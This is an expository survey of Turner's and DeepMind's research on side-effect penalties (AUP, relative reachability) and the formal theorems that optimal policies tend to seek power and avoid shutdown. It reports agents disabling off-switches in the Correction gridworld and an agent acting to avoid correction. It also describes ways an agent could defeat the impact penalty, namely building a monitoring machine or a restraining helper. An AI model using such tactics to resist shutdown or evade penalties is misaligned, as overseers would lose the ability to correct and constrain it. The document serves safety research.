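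Greater patience doesn't always change what an agent does. Turner shows that in a deterministic environment, the optimal action can depend on γ only if the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The agent in the gathering example can face this choice, and its optimal policy switches at γ = 0.87. In the room with the vase, both routes lead to the same reward, so the robot takes the shorter one and breaks the vase at every γ between 0 and 1.

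Whether gathering resources is worthwhile also depends on the length of the task. Suppose the agent doesn't discount but its work ends after N steps. It earns N if it starts work immediately and 2(N − 5) if it gathers first, so gathering is better only if N is greater than 10. A patient agent with a short task may therefore have no reason to gather more resources. This only partly answers the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to do so, because in Bostrom's paperclip example even a modest goal gave the agent endless work checking the result.

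### The cost to other goals

Turner uses "opportunity cost" in a formal sense that covers an action's effects on goals the agent doesn't have, which the cost of restraint leaves out. An action has an opportunity cost if it makes the agent more able to achieve one goal and less able to achieve another. In one of his illustrations, settlers who cultivate the soil improve their chances of a harvest but foul the water, which reduces their chances of having clean water to drink.

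The three-state world has the same feature. When an agent moves from the centre to green at γ = 0.9, its attainable utility for the green goal rises from 9 to 10. Its attainable utility for the purple goal falls from 9 to 8.1, because purple is now two steps away instead of one. Moving to purple has the opposite effect.

Turner proves that in a finite deterministic MDP with γ below 1, opportunity cost exists if and only if at least one state offers more than one possible future. A possible future is a discounted count of how often the agent visits each state under some policy. For example, if the agent goes from the centre to green and stays there, the count at γ = 0.9 is 1 for the centre, 9 for green and 0 for purple. The policy's total discounted reward is the sum of each state's count times its reward. Two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches produce the same future.

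The reasoning can be sketched in a few steps:

1. If every state has only one possible future, the agent has no meaningful choices. There is no alternative to give up, so there is no opportunity cost.
2. If some state has two possible futures, they must part somewhere. At that point one action leads to a state P and another to a different state Q.
3. Take a goal that pays only in P. An agent in P is paid at once, while an agent in Q needs at least one more step to get there, if it can get there at all. Its total from Q is therefore at most γ times its total from P.
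4. A goal that pays only in Q gives the opposite ranking. Whichever action the agent chooses, it does better for one of these goals and worse for the other.

The theorem has to compare actions with one another because an agent's prospects for different goals can change without any opportunity cost. For example, a train that can only go round a loop gets closer to one station as it moves away from another, but it gives nothing up because it has no other route.

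The condition is very weak, since any environment in which an agent can make a real choice meets it, and doing nothing is often one of the choices. We therefore can't expect an agent to act without any opportunity cost to other goals, but we can ask how large the cost is and whose goals it affects. Turner's method for reducing side effects, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent according to how much it changes its ability to achieve other goals.

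A small gain for the agent can come with a large loss for someone else. At γ = 0.99, the robot gains only 2% of its best total by going through the vase. Now take a goal that pays 1 for every step on which the vase is whole. Its attainable total is 100 at the start. If the robot breaks the vase after two steps, this goal has collected 1.99 and can't collect any more, a loss of 98%. (Percentages are safer than raw totals here, because multiplying a reward function by ten makes its totals ten times larger without changing any policy.)

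An agent may also have a great deal to gain without making anyone worse off, for example by gathering sunlight from an unused roof. What an optimal agent would forgo by holding back determines whether it has reason to make a change, and the loss in other attainable utilities measures how much the change would hurt. The worrying case is when an agent has much to gain from resources that other people need. Turner later proposed a "catastrophic convergence conjecture", which attributes catastrophes from badly chosen goals to the pursuit of power.

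### Reversible and irreversible choices

How long an opportunity cost lasts depends on whether the agent can go back. In the three-state world, an agent that has gone to green can still reach purple two steps later. For the purple goal, being in green instead of purple means a loss of 1 + γ in discounted reward, which is 1.9 at γ = 0.9 and 1.99 at γ = 0.99. The loss never exceeds two steps' reward, however patient the agent is.

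The total discounted reward that the agent can collect grows with γ, from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 100 at γ = 0.99. To compare different levels of patience, we multiply each total by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average reward per step. The purple goal is then worth 1 from purple, γ from the centre and γ² from green. These values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 at γ = 0.9, and 1, 0.99 and 0.98 at γ = 0.99. All three approach 1 as γ does.

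Turner proves a general version of this. If the agent can get from every state to every other, then in the limit as γ approaches 1, the normalised optimal value of a goal is the same from all states. This holds for every reward function and in stochastic environments. He credits Rohin Shah with the intuition that an infinitely patient agent can, in a sense, be in more than one place at once.

Now suppose that the doors to purple and green lock behind the agent. If it enters green, it can never reach purple, so the normalised value of the purple goal falls from γ to 0. In this case, the loss is larger for a more patient agent, at 0.99 when γ = 0.99 compared with 0.9 when γ = 0.9.

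We can also average over many goals by drawing the rewards for green and purple independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A very patient agent in the centre can choose the better of the two, which averages 2/3 per step. Once it has locked itself in green, it gets green's reward, which averages 1/2. Locking itself in therefore loses an average of 1/6 per step, and waiting doesn't recover the loss. In the reversible version, the average loss per step is zero in the limit.

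An irreversible action can cause a lasting loss when the agent gives up a state where it could have stayed, or a cycle of states it could have repeated, that was best for some goals. Turner shows that such losses still count in the limit. Not every irreversible action has this effect. If an agent leaves a corridor through a one-way door but couldn't have stayed there anyway, losing access to the corridor doesn't affect its long-run average reward.

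This matters when the designer has given the agent the wrong reward function and hopes to correct it later. Turner measures the damage as the agent's shortfall from the best possible total for the correct reward function, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible totals. Suppose a supervisor installs the right policy after t steps, and the agent can then be back where it started within k steps. The damage is at most

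1 − γ^(t + k)

whatever the correct reward function is. If correction takes 10 steps and the return takes 5, the limit is 79% at γ = 0.9 but only 14% at γ = 0.99. If the agent has to make an irreversible choice before anyone can correct it, this guarantee disappears. When the correct reward function might favour either option, every policy risks the maximum damage.

The guarantee also assumes that the supervisor can replace the agent's policy with any other. Turner calls this optimistic and notes that an agent may act to avoid correction. A patient agent with endless work has more reason to avoid it, even though patience tightens the guarantee's limit on damage.

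## Experiments that penalise changes in what can be achieved, from 2018

Researchers can test Turner's account of side effects. If breaking a vase is bad because it changes what an agent can achieve afterwards, an agent penalised for such changes should leave the vase alone, even if nobody has told it about vases. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner developed with several colleagues, penalises the agent for these changes. Victoria Krakovna's group at the AI laboratory DeepMind developed relative reachability, which penalises the loss of access to states, and later a method that rewards an agent for staying able to do future tasks.

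### The AUP penalty

AUP needs a value for each action as well as for each state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total that an agent collects if it takes action a in state s and behaves optimally from then on. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, numbered 1 to n, alongside the reward function R for the task. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues define the penalty as

penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

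where ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The scale is the sum of the auxiliary Q-values for doing nothing. Dividing by it means the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the robot in the room has γ = 0.99 and has moved one square, so it now stands beside the vase. Moving right breaks the vase, and moving up starts the detour. There are three auxiliary goals. The first gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the vase is whole, the second for each step the robot spends at the left end of its row, and the third for each step it spends at the right end.

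| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Move right | Move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Robot at the left end | 98.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Robot at the right end | 96.1 | 97.0 | 95.1 |

Moving right changes the three values by 99, 0.98 and 0.97, giving a penalty of 100.95. Moving up changes them by 0, 0.98 and 0.96, giving a penalty of 1.94. Neither move earns any task reward yet, so with a scale of 294.07 and λ = 0.67, the adjusted reward is −0.230 for moving right and −0.004 for moving up.

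With the penalties for the remaining moves included, the detour is worth about 0.93 from here and the direct route 0.73 (if the robot can stay in the room after delivering its box). Without the penalty, the direct route would be worth 0.970 and the detour 0.951.

This example is too easy, because one of the goals mentions the vase. The experiments used random goals.

### Lost states and future tasks

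Relative reachability looks at how far the agent is from each state. Suppose the agent would by default be n′ steps away from some state, and is now n steps away. In a deterministic environment that state adds

max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ)

to the penalty. With γ = 0.99, a state that should have been 3 steps away but is now 5 steps away adds 0.019, and one that the agent can no longer reach adds 0.970. A state that has come closer adds nothing. Relative reachability therefore ignores gains, while AUP penalises gains and losses alike. It also has to estimate the distance between every pair of states, which is 841 pairs for the 29 possible states of the room and a trillion for a million states.

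In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Their method draws a random state as a hypothetical future task and gives the agent a bonus based on γᴺ if it could reach that state in N steps. An agent that breaks the vase loses the bonus for every future task in which the vase is whole.

However, the bonus can also encourage what Krakovna and colleagues call interference. If a person is about to eat some sushi, future tasks involving the sushi will soon be impossible, so the agent can increase its bonus by taking the sushi away. To remove this incentive, they compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. The agent's bonus for a task is then the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′, where n is its own distance from the goal and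 n′ is the copy's. Saving the sushi adds nothing to the bonus, because the idle copy would have let the person eat it. They prove that in a deterministic environment no policy can collect a larger bonus than the default policy does, and that the incentives there are the same as under relative reachability.

### The gridworld tests

*Conservative Agency* tests AUP on five small grids, each with one possible side effect. In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner where it stays stuck, and in Damage it can bump into a pacing person. In Correction, it can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps. In Offset, the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting the vase back. In Interference, it can block a pallet on its way to a person.

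The agent got a reward of 1 for completing the task. The experimenters subtracted 2 from its score for causing the side effect, but the agent never observed this penalty. Each of the 30 auxiliary reward functions gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, so none contained information about crates or people. One version of AUP learned entirely by trial and error, over 6,000 episodes. The others used a perfect model of the grid to plan nine steps ahead.

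| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP by trial and error | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
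| AUP, penalising decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In Correction, the penalty can miss a delayed effect. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996, an agent that disables the switch at once can collect 250. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so its Q-value is 249. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of 250, and the trial-and-error agent disables the switch. The planning version compares what the agent could achieve nine steps later, by which time an idle agent is off. It lets itself be shut down without completing the task, which the experimenters count as the best outcome.

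Five random goals were enough to discourage the agent from pushing the crate into the corner, which supports the diagnosis. If a random goal had nothing to do with crates, the experimenters would have needed an enormous number of them before one happened to have this effect.

The table is weaker evidence that AUP is better than relative reachability. Turner and colleagues credit AUP's better results to two design choices, penalising gains as well as losses and comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the same design choices.

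In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues ran similar tests comparing a future-task agent with one that gets a bonus for being able to return to its starting state. Both agents avoided breaking a vase. In another room, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal, and no way of moving it allowed a return to the exact starting state. The agent with the return bonus would lose the bonus however it moved the box, and it pushed the box into a corner. The future-task agent pushed it to the side. The future-task agent took the sushi in every episode without a default policy and in none with one.

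These results come from a version that calculates the bonus exactly. That version ran out of memory in a room with three boxes. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the bonus averaged 1.04 side effects in that room, compared with 3 for an agent without a bonus.

### SafeLife

A gridworld has a few dozen states, and its side effects are immediate. Turner and colleagues therefore tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of tasks with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid, creating or destroying cells. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green cells don't affect its reward, and the experimenters measure side effects by how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from what it would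 have been without the agent.

Random rewards for billions of states would be too hard to learn, so AUP needed another source of auxiliary goals. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. Its observations were used to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, to reduce each view of the grid to a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning the Q-values for it and then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty. The table compares the result with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

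| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

The agents were tested in the same environments they were trained in, and the results depended on which environments the generator had produced. In a further set of runs on the first task, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, compared with 28% in the earlier runs.

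A simpler penalty than AUP's penalises the agent for every cell that differs from its starting value. On the second and third tasks, it reduced side effects more than AUP did, though the agent earned less reward. Little changes by itself in those tasks, so penalising any change comes close to the experimenters' own measure of side effects. On the task where yellow cells appear at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. AUP did well on this task, which is the best test of Turner's view that attainable utility matters more than physical change.

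The finding that one auxiliary reward is enough also needs some qualification. That reward came from a network trained on views of the grid, though nobody designed it to protect green cells. When Turner and colleagues used a random weighting of the picture instead, the penalty did little on three of the four tasks. On the fourth it cut side effects by 48%, although they elsewhere describe its performance there as extremely poor. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, which surprised them because more had helped in the gridworlds.

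AUP also learned faster than PPO once the penalty began. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty was guiding the agent towards the task, so some of AUP's success may have had little to do with preserving options.

### Why random goals can stand in for human ones

Turner and colleagues suggest that the optimal values of different reward functions tend to rise and fall together. Destroying something makes many goals harder to achieve, so it will probably hinder both a randomly chosen goal and the one people have in mind.

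A rough check is possible in the room with the vase, where the robot can reach all 29 states while the vase is whole but only the 15 broken-vase states afterwards. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, a very patient robot goes to the best state it can reach and stays there. Before the vase is broken, the chance that this state has a whole vase is 14/29, or 48%, so breaking the vase makes about half of all random goals harder to achieve. The chance that it makes none of five random goals harder to achieve is (15/29)⁵, or about 4%.

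As in the three-state world, the agent receives only a small penalty for changes it can quickly reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from one state to another and back within k steps each way, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. So the SafeLife agent could move crates with little penalty, as long as it could put them back.

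The correlation gets weaker as the world gets bigger. In the room, the best of 29 random rewards averages 0.967 and the best of 15 averages 0.938, so breaking the vase lowers the reward by 0.029 per step on average. Adding ten light switches that the robot can flip raises the number of states to 29,696 with the vase whole and 15,360 with it broken. The robot still loses about half its options, but the best remaining one is almost as good, and the average loss falls to about 0.00003. A designer would have to raise λ about a thousandfold to get the same protection.

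Krakovna has made the related objection that a random goal in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Preserving the ability to achieve such goals protects nothing people care about. Auxiliary goals learned from useful tasks might do better. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and using those three goals for the penalty in a more ambitious job. But the designer has to choose the tasks, which is some of the work that random goals were supposed to avoid.

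Even with well-chosen goals, the penalty measures only changes in what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent harms people without changing its own abilities, the penalty is zero, which is why some later methods account for other people's options.

### The cost of penalising good effects

Because AUP penalises gains in ability, it also discourages changes that people would welcome. For example, an agent that builds a bridge is penalised because the bridge makes many goals easier to achieve. Penalising only losses would avoid this, but the version of AUP that did so failed Correction. Staying on increases the agent's abilities compared with being off, so that version could disable the off-switch without penalty.

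Turner proposes starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Suppose a reasonable plan is worth 0.5 and has an impact of 1, while a catastrophic plan is worth 1 and has an impact of 10. The agent picks the plan with the highest worth minus λ times impact. It does nothing while λ is above 0.5, follows the reasonable plan until λ falls to about 0.056, and then switches to the catastrophic plan. The designer can therefore stop lowering λ well before the catastrophe. But if the impact measure assigns the catastrophic plan only 1.5, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to that plan when λ falls to about 0.67, and never chooses the reasonable plan.

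The method therefore works only as well as its measure of impact. Rohin Shah doubts that any measure can at once avoid relying on human values, rule out every catastrophe and leave the agent able to do useful work. The experiments can't settle this, because none of their tasks required a large change to the world. They show, however, that λ can be too high. With λ above 1, the gridworld agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and left it unable to achieve any auxiliary goal. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when λ was large.

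### The choice of baseline

Each of these penalties compares what the agent does with a baseline, and each baseline creates its own problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and so has a reason to stop them. For this reason, an agent using one version of AUP blocked the pallet.

A baseline in which the agent never acted avoids this problem but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In Offset, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken if the agent had done nothing. After the agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase, it still incurs a penalty while the vase is intact, so it puts the vase back on the belt.

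AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which prevents the agent from putting the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues object that this comparison also stops the agent from correcting the effects of its earlier actions. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the penalty includes future effects, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the agent's penalty.

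They prefer to compare the agent with a copy that never left the house, which gives it a reason to close the door. To stop it from also returning the rescued vase to the belt, they would have the task reward cover every state in which the vase is intact, not just the rescue. The designer must then specify which effects belong to the task, which they consider reasonable. They leave open how to define doing nothing in environments without such an action.

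### Gaining power while the penalty stays small

A capable agent might find ways to gain power without changing its measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. Turner himself described one in 2020. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is for the agent to stay on. The agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and, whenever the agent pursues that goal, limits its chance of survival to what it was before. The agent could then gain any amount of power for its real goal while its measured ability to survive stayed the same.

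Turner's remedy was to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal and penalise the agent for getting better at that task, not counting the reward it collects immediately. The agent then can't become more able to achieve its goal without being penalised, so the trick with the machine no longer works. On the Correction grid, this version disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. But it no longer protects the vase, because the vase makes no difference to the robot's own task.

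Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, found a way around this version too. The agent builds a powerful helper that pursues the same goal and restrains the agent. After that, the agent's own options are the same whatever it does, even if it does nothing, so the penalty is zero. Building the helper can also escape the penalty, which measures only the difference in value between working and pausing. If the agent finishes the helper on time, the helper spends its first turn restraining the agent. If the agent pauses and finishes one turn late, the helper starts on the goal at once. Working and pausing are then worth the same.

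Armstrong's general point was that an agent can defeat the penalty if it can restrict its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what it could do later. Turner basically agreed, but he expected a better design to be possible because earlier problems with AUP had proved fixable. The agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife could not build helpers, so those experiments can't test this objection.

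### A more general penalty in 2026

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty but change its inputs. They list three limitations of the original: it requires optimal Q-values for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable.

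Their version replaces the Q-values with any scores that compare an action with a cautious alternative, such as ratings from smaller language models. It also raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it after a safe one. Over time, this keeps the rate of harm near or below a target that the user sets, if the system observes the harm and the cautious alternative is always harmless.

One experiment compares an adjustable λ with a fixed λ in a gridworld where an agent has to cross cells inhabited by animals, which are common in summer and scarce in winter. When both agents caused harm on about 22.5% to 23% of steps, the agent with the adjustable λ earned a reward of 70 and the agent with the fixed λ earned 62. In a winter test, the fixed-λ agent waited for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while the adjustable-λ agent visited 36 but did more harm.

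The change makes the penalty practical for systems whose Q-values nobody can compute. It also makes the penalty less closely connected to Turner's diagnosis, because a language model's rating of an action need not depend on what anyone can achieve afterwards.

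## The proof that most reward functions favour keeping options, 2019 to 2021

Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed when a particular utility function leads an agent to strip a region of resources, but not how many utility functions do so. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, asked how often a given action would be optimal if reward functions were drawn at random. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, did not need the random draw. They took any reward function and considered every way of reassigning its rewards among states. In environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer under at least half of these reassignments.

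### Options as visit distributions

The 2021 paper uses a small example environment. In a slightly simplified version, the agent starts at a fork and can go up, left or right. Up leads to a terminal state. Left leads to L1, where the agent can stay or move to L2, but from L2 it has to return to L1. Right leads to R1, where the agent can stay or move to R2, and from R2 it can stay or return to R1.

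In his theorem on opportunity cost, Turner described a possible future by a discounted count of the agent's visits to each state. The 2021 paper uses the term "visit distribution" for this count, and it treats the visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there. These are the options at γ = 0.5:

| Starting state | What the agent does | Discounted visits |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Stays | Terminal 2 |
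| L1 | Stays | L1 2 |
| L1 | Alternates between L1 and L2 | L1 1.33, L2 0.67 |
| R1 | Stays | R1 2 |
| R1 | Moves to R2 and stays | R1 1, R2 1 |
| R1 | Alternates between R1 and R2 | R1 1.33, R2 0.67 |

The visits in each row add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2.

Counting reachable states would miss a difference between L1 and R1, because both give access to two states. An agent on the right can settle in either state, but an agent on the left can't settle in L2.

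Some options can be removed without lowering the most reward an agent can collect under any reward function. The paper's term for such an option is "dominated". Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated, because the agent does at least as well by going to whichever state has the higher reward and staying there. Alternating on the left is not dominated, because it is the only way to collect L2's reward more than once.

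### The POWER formula

Turner starts from an informal idea of power as the ability to achieve goals in general. A natural first way to measure this is to average a state's optimal value over many reward functions.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one draw and 2/3 for two. In the terminal state, the agent therefore gets an average reward of 1/2 per step. From R1 it can settle in the better of two states, for an average of 2/3 per step. From L1 it gets the better of the two rewards on odd-numbered steps, but on even-numbered steps it is always in L1, where the reward averages 1/2.

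The average optimal value needs three corrections before it is a good measure of control over the future:

1. Subtract the reward for the present state. The agent is already there, so nothing it does next can change that reward.
2. Divide by γ. The remaining rewards all lie at least one step ahead, and this removes the discount for that first step.
3. Multiply by 1 − γ, as before, so that the total doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

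The result is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

with the average taken over the reward functions. At γ = 0.9, for example, the average optimal value of R1 is 6.5. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 6, dividing by 0.9 gives 6.67, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.67.

| | Terminal state | L1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimal value, γ = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 66.5 |
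| POWER, any γ | 1/2 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 2/3 |
| POWER, γ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| POWER, γ = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The POWER of L1 falls as the agent becomes more patient, because L2 is available only every other step. A very impatient agent cares only about the next step, for which L1 and R1 both offer a choice of two states.

With independent rewards like these, POWER takes its minimum value, the average reward, exactly when the agent has only one possible future. A compulsory wait also lowers POWER. In Turner's example from 2019, the agent can choose immediately between two places to settle from one state, but must wait one step before choosing among three from another. The first state has a POWER of 2/3, and the second has (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is higher only if γ is above 2/3.

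Empowerment, an older measure of an agent's control, is the amount of information the agent's actions carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about. Turner objects that the result can depend on the choice of n, which is arbitrary. In the example environment, empowerment is the same at L1 and R1 for every n, because from each the agent can reach either of two states n steps later. POWER is higher at R1 because from there the agent can settle in either state.

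POWER depends on which reward functions are in the average. If the only reward function in it rewards the terminal state and no other state, the terminal state has the highest POWER.

### The trouble with drawing goals at random

In 2019, Turner assumed that every state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. Under this assumption, if a very patient agent's undominated options all end with it settling in some state, each of these end states is equally likely to be the best. An action that leads to three out of four of them therefore has a three-quarters chance of being optimal.

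Turner also wanted a direct link between POWER and optimal behaviour. Under one theorem, if rewards are uniform and one set of paths contributes more than 100 times as much to a state's POWER as another, it is more than 50 times as likely to be optimal. But a path's contribution counts only the reward functions for which that path is optimal. We must therefore know how often the path is optimal before we can calculate its contribution, which makes the theorem partly circular. He toned down his interpretation after two other AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out the problem.

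The random draw was a problem because designers don't choose each state's reward at random. Turner conceded that a distribution could be tailored to make any part of an environment the likely destination. Even the shape of the distribution can matter. In one small environment from the 2019 paper, two routes are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are uniformly distributed, but one of them is optimal about 54% of the time at γ = 0.5 if high rewards are more common than low ones.

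### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Turner and colleagues got around this by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements. The orbit of a reward function is the set of every reward function we can get by reassigning its rewards among the states. With six states and six different rewards, the orbit has 720 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the other five have a reward of 0, it has only six.

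An action a tends to be optimal over another action b if every orbit contains at least as many reward functions under which a is strictly better as reward functions under which b is strictly better. It follows that a is at least as good as b under at least half of the reward functions in every orbit. This is what "most" means in the paper, and it is weaker than the word suggests. For example, a constant reward function is the only member of its orbit and makes all actions equally good, so its orbit meets the condition.

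The definition also covers uncertainty about the goal. Suppose one reward function has a 70% chance of being the goal and another has a 30% chance. Each way of reassigning the states, applied to both functions at once, gives a distribution over reward functions, and these distributions form an orbit. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, reassigning the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, and the inequality has to hold for it. The 2021 results therefore cover independent random rewards as a special case.

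### The swap behind the theorems

To compare left with right in the example environment, we pair L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, then swap the rewards within each pair. The table shows this swap for two reward functions and an agent that maximises its average reward per step.

| Reward function | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 | Best average on the left | Best average on the right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
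| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Left |
| First, after the swap | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Right |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Right |
| Second, after the swap | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Right |

The swap turns the first reward function, which favours left, into one that favours right. The second favours right both before and after the swap. When its reward of 0.9 moves from R2 to L2, the agent can collect it only every other step, so it does better by staying in R2 and collecting 0.6 every step.

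The general proof works the same way at any discount rate:

1. Every future on the left has a twin on the right that visits the paired states at the same times. After the swap, the twin earns what the original earned before. The best total on the right is now at least as high as the best total on the left used to be.
2. The futures on the left match only some of those on the right. After the swap, the best total on the left is therefore no higher than the best total on the right used to be.
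3. If left was better before the swap, right must be better after it.
4. Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so no two reward functions turn into the same one. In every orbit, each member that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and the first group can't outnumber the second.

In his dissertation, Turner states the last step as a separate lemma. To prove that a claim holds for "most" reward functions, it is enough to find a single reassignment of states that turns every reward function for which the claim fails into one for which it holds.

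The lemma guarantees only that the share is at least half, and the true share can be larger. If we keep the rewards of the fork and the terminal state at 0, there are 24 ways to assign 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 to the other four states. Going right is better in 16 of them and going left in 8.

### The four main results

All four results require one set of options to contain a copy of another. This means that swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one.

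By Proposition 6.6, if the options at one state include a copy of all the undominated options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under most distributions of reward functions, for every γ from 0 to 1. In the example, R1 meets this condition relative to L1. R1 also has an undominated option outside the copy, which is to settle in R2. When the first state has such an extra option, then for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, it is false that the second state has at least as much POWER as the first under most distributions.

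Proposition 6.9, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it, compares two actions that take the agent into regions it won't otherwise reach, where one region contains a copy of the other. Moving into the larger region then tends to be optimal at any discount rate. For the larger region also to offer more POWER, the agent must be unable to return to the fork after choosing the smaller one. Going right meets these conditions when compared with going left, as does going left compared with going up.

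Both propositions hold for impatient agents as well as patient ones, but they are hard to apply because the copy has to match step by step. If we lengthened the path to R1 by one step, the futures on the right would no longer visit the paired states at the same times as those on the left, and the proof would fail. A sufficiently impatient agent might then prefer left for most reward functions.

Theorem 6.13 avoids this difficulty by considering only average reward, the limiting case of a perfectly patient agent. Only the share of time that the agent eventually spends in each state then matters, not the timing of its early steps. An agent that settles in R1 eventually spends all its time there, while one that alternates between L1 and L2 spends half its time in each. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. The theorem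 also requires that the other undominated patterns share no states with either set, because otherwise the swap would change their value too and could invalidate the comparison.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to states in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least two such states, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than a given one of them is at least as good as ending up in it. If it can reach at least three, the reverse is false.

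This result covers where the agent ends up, but not the states it passes through on the way. For most reward functions, a household robot won't stand in the exact centre of a room for ever, although it may cross the centre many times. Shutdown is different because it is a terminal state, which the robot can't leave, so the robot can avoid ending up there only by never entering it.

### Shutdown as one end state among ten

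Suppose an agent can reach any of ten terminal states, one of which represents shutdown, and must eventually stay in one of them. Each state has a different reward, and the agent maximises its average reward per step. Only the final state counts towards this average, so the agent goes to the terminal state with the highest reward.

There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different rewards to ten states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 362,880 of them, or one in ten. In the other nine-tenths, the optimal policy avoids shutdown only because another state has the highest reward.

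The opportunity costs are just as lopsided. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the highest of the ten averages 0.909. An agent that has to accept shutdown gets 0.5 on average, a loss of 0.409 per step. If someone removes the shutdown state instead, the agent still has nine states to choose from and loses only 0.009 per step on average.

The one-in-ten figure depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the model also records which of nine places the robot was standing in when it shut down, there are nine shutdown states and nine others, and a shutdown state is best in half of the assignments. Corollary 6.14 still applies to each shutdown state separately, but not to the nine together.

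The result also depends on how patient the agent is, which is set by its discount factor γ. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.5 per step from the next step, and a better state gives 0.6 per step but takes five steps longer to reach, with no reward on the way. The agent avoids shutdown only if 0.6γ⁵ is greater than 0.5, which requires γ above about 0.96. For any γ below 1, the agent would choose shutdown if the two rewards were close enough.

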